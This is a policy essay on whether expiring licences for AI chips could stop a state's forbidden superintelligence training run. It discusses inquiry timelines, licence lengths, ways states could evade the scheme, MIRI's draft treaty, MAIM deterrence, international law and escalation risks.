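An authoriser can stop signing licences in seconds, but finding out which ones to refuse takes longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set deadlines for this kind of inquiry in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If an intelligence agency noticed the cluster on day 20 of the 100-day run, the inquiry might go like this:

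1. On day 20, a government asks the suspected state for an explanation. The state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it.
2. On day 25, the answer convinces nobody, and the treaty's council takes two days to approve an inspection.
3. On day 27, the council calls for the inspection, and the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.
4. On day 28, the inspectors start work. They need two days to establish that the chips are training a forbidden model.
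5. On day 30, the authoriser stops signing licences for those chips.

The 36-hour, five-day and 24-hour limits come from the draft. The two-day periods are optimistic guesses, because the council consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to an inspection.

The agency might not find the cluster by day 20 either. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. A developer who spread the 29,000 chips over 29 sites might stay hidden for much of the run.

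The authoriser also has to work out which chips belong to the run. It has a device ID for each chip, but a government could order its chips through several companies. Refusing every licence in the country would avoid this problem, but it would also stop chips outside the run. If the country had a million locked chips, about 33 others would stop for each one in the run.

Once the authoriser has decided, the delay depends on what the owner has left:

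days until a chip stops = days left on its current licence + (licence length × number of spare licences)

If every chip has a six-day licence renewed just before the decision and there are no spare licences, the run stops on day 36. If each chip also has five spare licences, the run continues until day 66.

An owner with a bigger fleet could use the warning to speed up. Suppose it has 290,000 locked chips and has put only a tenth of them on the forbidden run. When the first renewal fails, it moves all of them over. With an average of three days left on each licence, the fleet can still do:

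290,000 × 3 = 870,000 chip-days

That brings the run from 30% to 60% complete. With 90-day licences, the fleet would finish the run in a week. An authoriser should therefore limit both the total unused allowance an owner can hold and the length of each licence.

### How long should a licence last?

The table assumes that the authoriser decides on day 30 and that the owner renewed every licence just before that. The last column applies to lawful owners who have no spares and whose licences expire at different times.

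| Licence length | Day the run stops, no spares | Day the run stops, one spare per chip | Lawful chips that stop if the licence service fails for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31 | 32 | All |
| 6 days | 36 | 42 | 17% |
| 30 days | 60 | 90 | 3% |
| 90 days | Finishes on day 100 | Finishes on day 100 | 1% |

A 90-day licence is almost useless here because the authoriser would have to refuse renewals by day 10 to stop the run, before the agency had noticed the cluster. If the licences expired at different times, some chips would stop early, but the developer would still complete about 75% of the run.

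Daily licences would stop the run only five days sooner than six-day ones, and if the licensing system failed for a single day, every lawful chip could stop. At $2 per chip per hour, halting the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 for a day would cost nearly $1 billion. That risk hardly seems worth taking to save five days when the inquiry took ten days.

With a faster training run, the length of the inquiry is a bigger problem than the length of the licence. A developer with 290,000 chips could finish in ten days, before the inspectors reported. Shorter licences wouldn't help unless the authoriser acted first and investigated afterwards. Scher and colleagues would allow something like this by requiring owners to power off chips if inspectors can't verify what they are doing. Honest owners would also bear this burden of proof.

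Their draft also lets inspectors treat sites differently, according to how likely each is to do AI work and how sensitive it is. An authoriser could set licence lengths the same way. Clusters big enough for frontier training might get one-day licences, and a hospital's few servers might get 90-day ones. Most lawful users, though not the large cloud companies, would then be safe from a short licensing failure.

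### What the target could do next

Withholding licences stops the chips but leaves the partly trained model intact. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a run that stopped on day 36 could resume from there whenever the owner found other chips or got new licences. The authoriser would have to keep refusing licences for as long as the ban mattered. An air strike might also miss some copies of the model, but the state would have to replace the destroyed chips.

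The state could move the model to unlocked chips, which are plentiful. It would need another 64 days to finish the run on the equivalent of 29,000 H100s. The authoriser would no longer have any influence over the run, and other governments would again have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and strikes. If the state broke the lock instead, they would face the same choice later. These two responses are the most likely to lead back to force.

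Renting chips abroad would be cheaper than buying them. At $2 an hour, the whole forbidden run would cost:

2.9 million chip-days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. But Ansari points out that a customer could split the work among several companies. If ten companies each hosted a tenth of a run of 10²⁶ operations, each would see only 10²⁵, and a warning set at half of 10²⁶ would never go off. To detect such a run, the companies would have to share their records.

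Under the MIRI draft, states outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor their use, and members could ban such rentals if necessary. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could work without every country joining. Stopping a training run on rented chips shouldn't require force, since the cloud company can close the account, unless the host government sides with the customer.

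Retaliation is harder to predict. The target could withhold something the authoriser's country needs, as China did when it restricted exports of several rare-earth metals in April 2025, soon after new US tariffs. It could seize the assets of companies that helped run the licensing scheme, or attack the licence servers. An attack on the servers would also shut down chips in other countries, which might turn those countries against the authoriser, but it would make it harder for the target to get its own licences back.

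### Where disablement fits in the leading proposals

Al Ramiah and colleagues give the switch the most prominent role. In their "Compute Pause Button", licence renewals could be automatic in normal times, but the authority would refuse them when a chip moved to a prohibited country, came under the control of a banned user or fell under new export rules. They rate the firmware version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. They combine the switch with chip tracking and legal controls because they don't expect it to work alone. If a violation still occurred, regulators could seize the chips or fine the data centre. Both penalties require a government that controls the site and wants to enforce the rules, so they would do little if the government itself was training the model.

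MIRI's draft treaty is stricter about training and relies less on remote deactivation, which it lists as one possible way to verify how owners use their chips, alongside cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth the size of the forbidden run in the example, and would put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents under inspection. Scher and colleagues doubt that existing chips are secure enough for remote checks, so they would start by moving the chips to declared sites. Moving them there would also make them easier to disable by other means.

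The draft gives the treaty's council the power to deactivate chips remotely, but the council must act unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto the disabling of its own chips. Any single member, however, may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attack, if it has credible evidence of a violation and the action is necessary and proportionate. The council reviews such an action but doesn't have to approve it in advance. The draft would therefore make remote deactivation, the mildest way to stop either superpower's chips, harder to authorise than a military attack.

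Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. A state that did use force would have to explain publicly what it was targeting, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this order and the same training limits. It requires a site to shut down if inspectors can't verify its chips, but doesn't mention remote deactivation. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July and still acknowledged that the political will for it didn't exist.

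Scher and colleagues mention two stronger versions of the switch as ways to discourage members from leaving. The United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's clusters, or new chips could need licences from several countries. The draft adopts neither, and instead requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. If the state stopped cooperating, it would have time for three 100-day training runs before the notice expired.

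The central idea of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that endangers them. Governments would begin with mild disruption and escalate only if the rival continued. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) names location checks and inspections of data centres as measures that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Under MAIM, withholding licences could be a step between a diplomatic warning and a cyberattack.

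Critics say MAIM lacks a clear trigger. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM doesn't currently meet these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research by AI systems is already a clear red line, and that some ambiguity can be useful. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time needed at months to years.

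Whether a licensing scheme would work depends heavily on who is right about how much time governments would have. Six-day licences would be short enough if governments had months. If they had only days, the inquiry alone would take too long, and an authoriser would have to refuse renewals at the first sign of trouble.

### Would it be legal?

No current treaty covers digital licences for chips, so lawyers would have to rely on general rules. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, judges a cyber operation by whether its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. On that test, shutting down 29,000 chips without damaging them would probably not be a use of force, but disabling a hospital's computers might be if it caused deaths. Some governments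 set a lower bar. France said in 2019 that it didn't rule out treating a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force.

An action short of force can still be illegal if it coerces a state in matters that are its own to decide. Sending a command that shuts down another country's computers looks like interference, while declining to sign a new licence looks more like refusing to trade, which states may generally do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States' trade embargo on Nicaragua didn't break the general rule against intervention, but did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries. Refusing to renew a licence could similarly be illegal if the authoriser had promised to keep renewing it.

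If withholding licences would otherwise be illegal, the authoriser's government might defend it as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Withholding licences fits the standard conditions for countermeasures unusually well. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these conditions in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, should be reversible as far as possible and must end when the other state complies.

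A state can respond this way only if the other state has first broken an international obligation. Without a treaty limiting AI training, a government that trains a large model on its own soil has probably broken none. Breaking US export rules wouldn't be enough, because those rules are American law. The responding state is also supposed to give notice and offer to negotiate, which would allow the owner of a large fleet time to move its chips to the forbidden training run. The commission allows urgent measures without this notice when a state needs them to protect its rights, and an authoriser would surely rely on that exception.

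Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to self-defence, as does MIRI's draft. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject striking first at a threat that isn't imminent. A training run is at most preparation for something else, so the self-defence argument seems weak under current law. Governments that came to fear superintelligence might change their view.

Consent from the right party makes the position much simpler. If a cloud company in Malaysia accepted the lock in its purchase contract, a refusal to renew its license would mostly be a commercial matter between the company and its supplier. But the company can't consent on behalf of its government, which might object if the shutdown affected public services. Someone who bought smuggled chips would never have agreed to the lock.

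A government can consent in advance by joining a treaty. Members of MIRI's proposed treaty would agree that a Protective Action that meets the treaty's conditions isn't an act of aggression, and that they won't retaliate against it. This agreement would bind only members, and even between them its effect on military action is doubtful, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. Agreeing that someone may refuse to renew a licence doesn't conflict with the Charter. Consent is therefore a much firmer legal basis for switching off chips than for bombing them.

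### Would it make war less likely?

The case for disablement is that it would give governments a reversible measure to try before using force. They could also apply it gradually. During negotiations, the authoriser could renew licences for one day at a time, or for only half of the chips. A leader whose chips have been disabled can accept a deal and have them switched back on, which is easier to explain at home than giving in after an air strike.

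A remote off switch could also fill a gap in MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. With a switch, the chips would stop without the authoriser's signature, so it wouldn't have to break into a well-defended data centre. However, a government that had protected its projects so thoroughly against sabotage would be unlikely to leave its chips dependent on a foreign licence.

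That dependence could make a confrontation happen sooner. A state that expected to lose its licences would have reason to start its training run early, stockpile licences or buy unlocked chips. Rivals might take any of these as a sign that it was about to break the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and replacing locked chips with unlocked ones could look like one. The authoriser's government might also decide to use its switch while it still worked, because each shipment of unlocked chips would make the switch less useful.

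A mild measure is also easier to use, and governments might use it more often. Suppose that without a switch, one dispute in ten ends in an attack, and that a switch reduces this to one in 25. If the switch also led governments to start three times as many disputes, the expected number of attacks would rise:

without a switch: 10 disputes × 10% = 1 attack

with a switch: 30 disputes × 4% = 1.2 attacks

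The break-even point is 2.5 times as many disputes. Nobody knows the real figures, but the speed limit on Ukraine's drones in October 2026 suggests that officials who control such a switch may use it for purposes the hardware's users never agreed to.

Whether disablement could replace force probably depends on the target. If a state has no other source of chips, disablement could well make a strike unnecessary. Against China, it would at best delay unauthorized training, and could make relations worse in the meantime.

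It also matters whether both sides have a switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. An American lock on exported chips would let the United States disable China's chips but not the reverse. If the United States and China each had to approve the other's licences, neither would gain much by stopping the other's chips first, because a government whose chips had stopped could still refuse to renew its rival's licences. That would no longer be true if one side had secretly stockpiled unlocked chips. The permanent kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention would be riskier than expiring licences, since neither government could restore the other's chips after the dispute.
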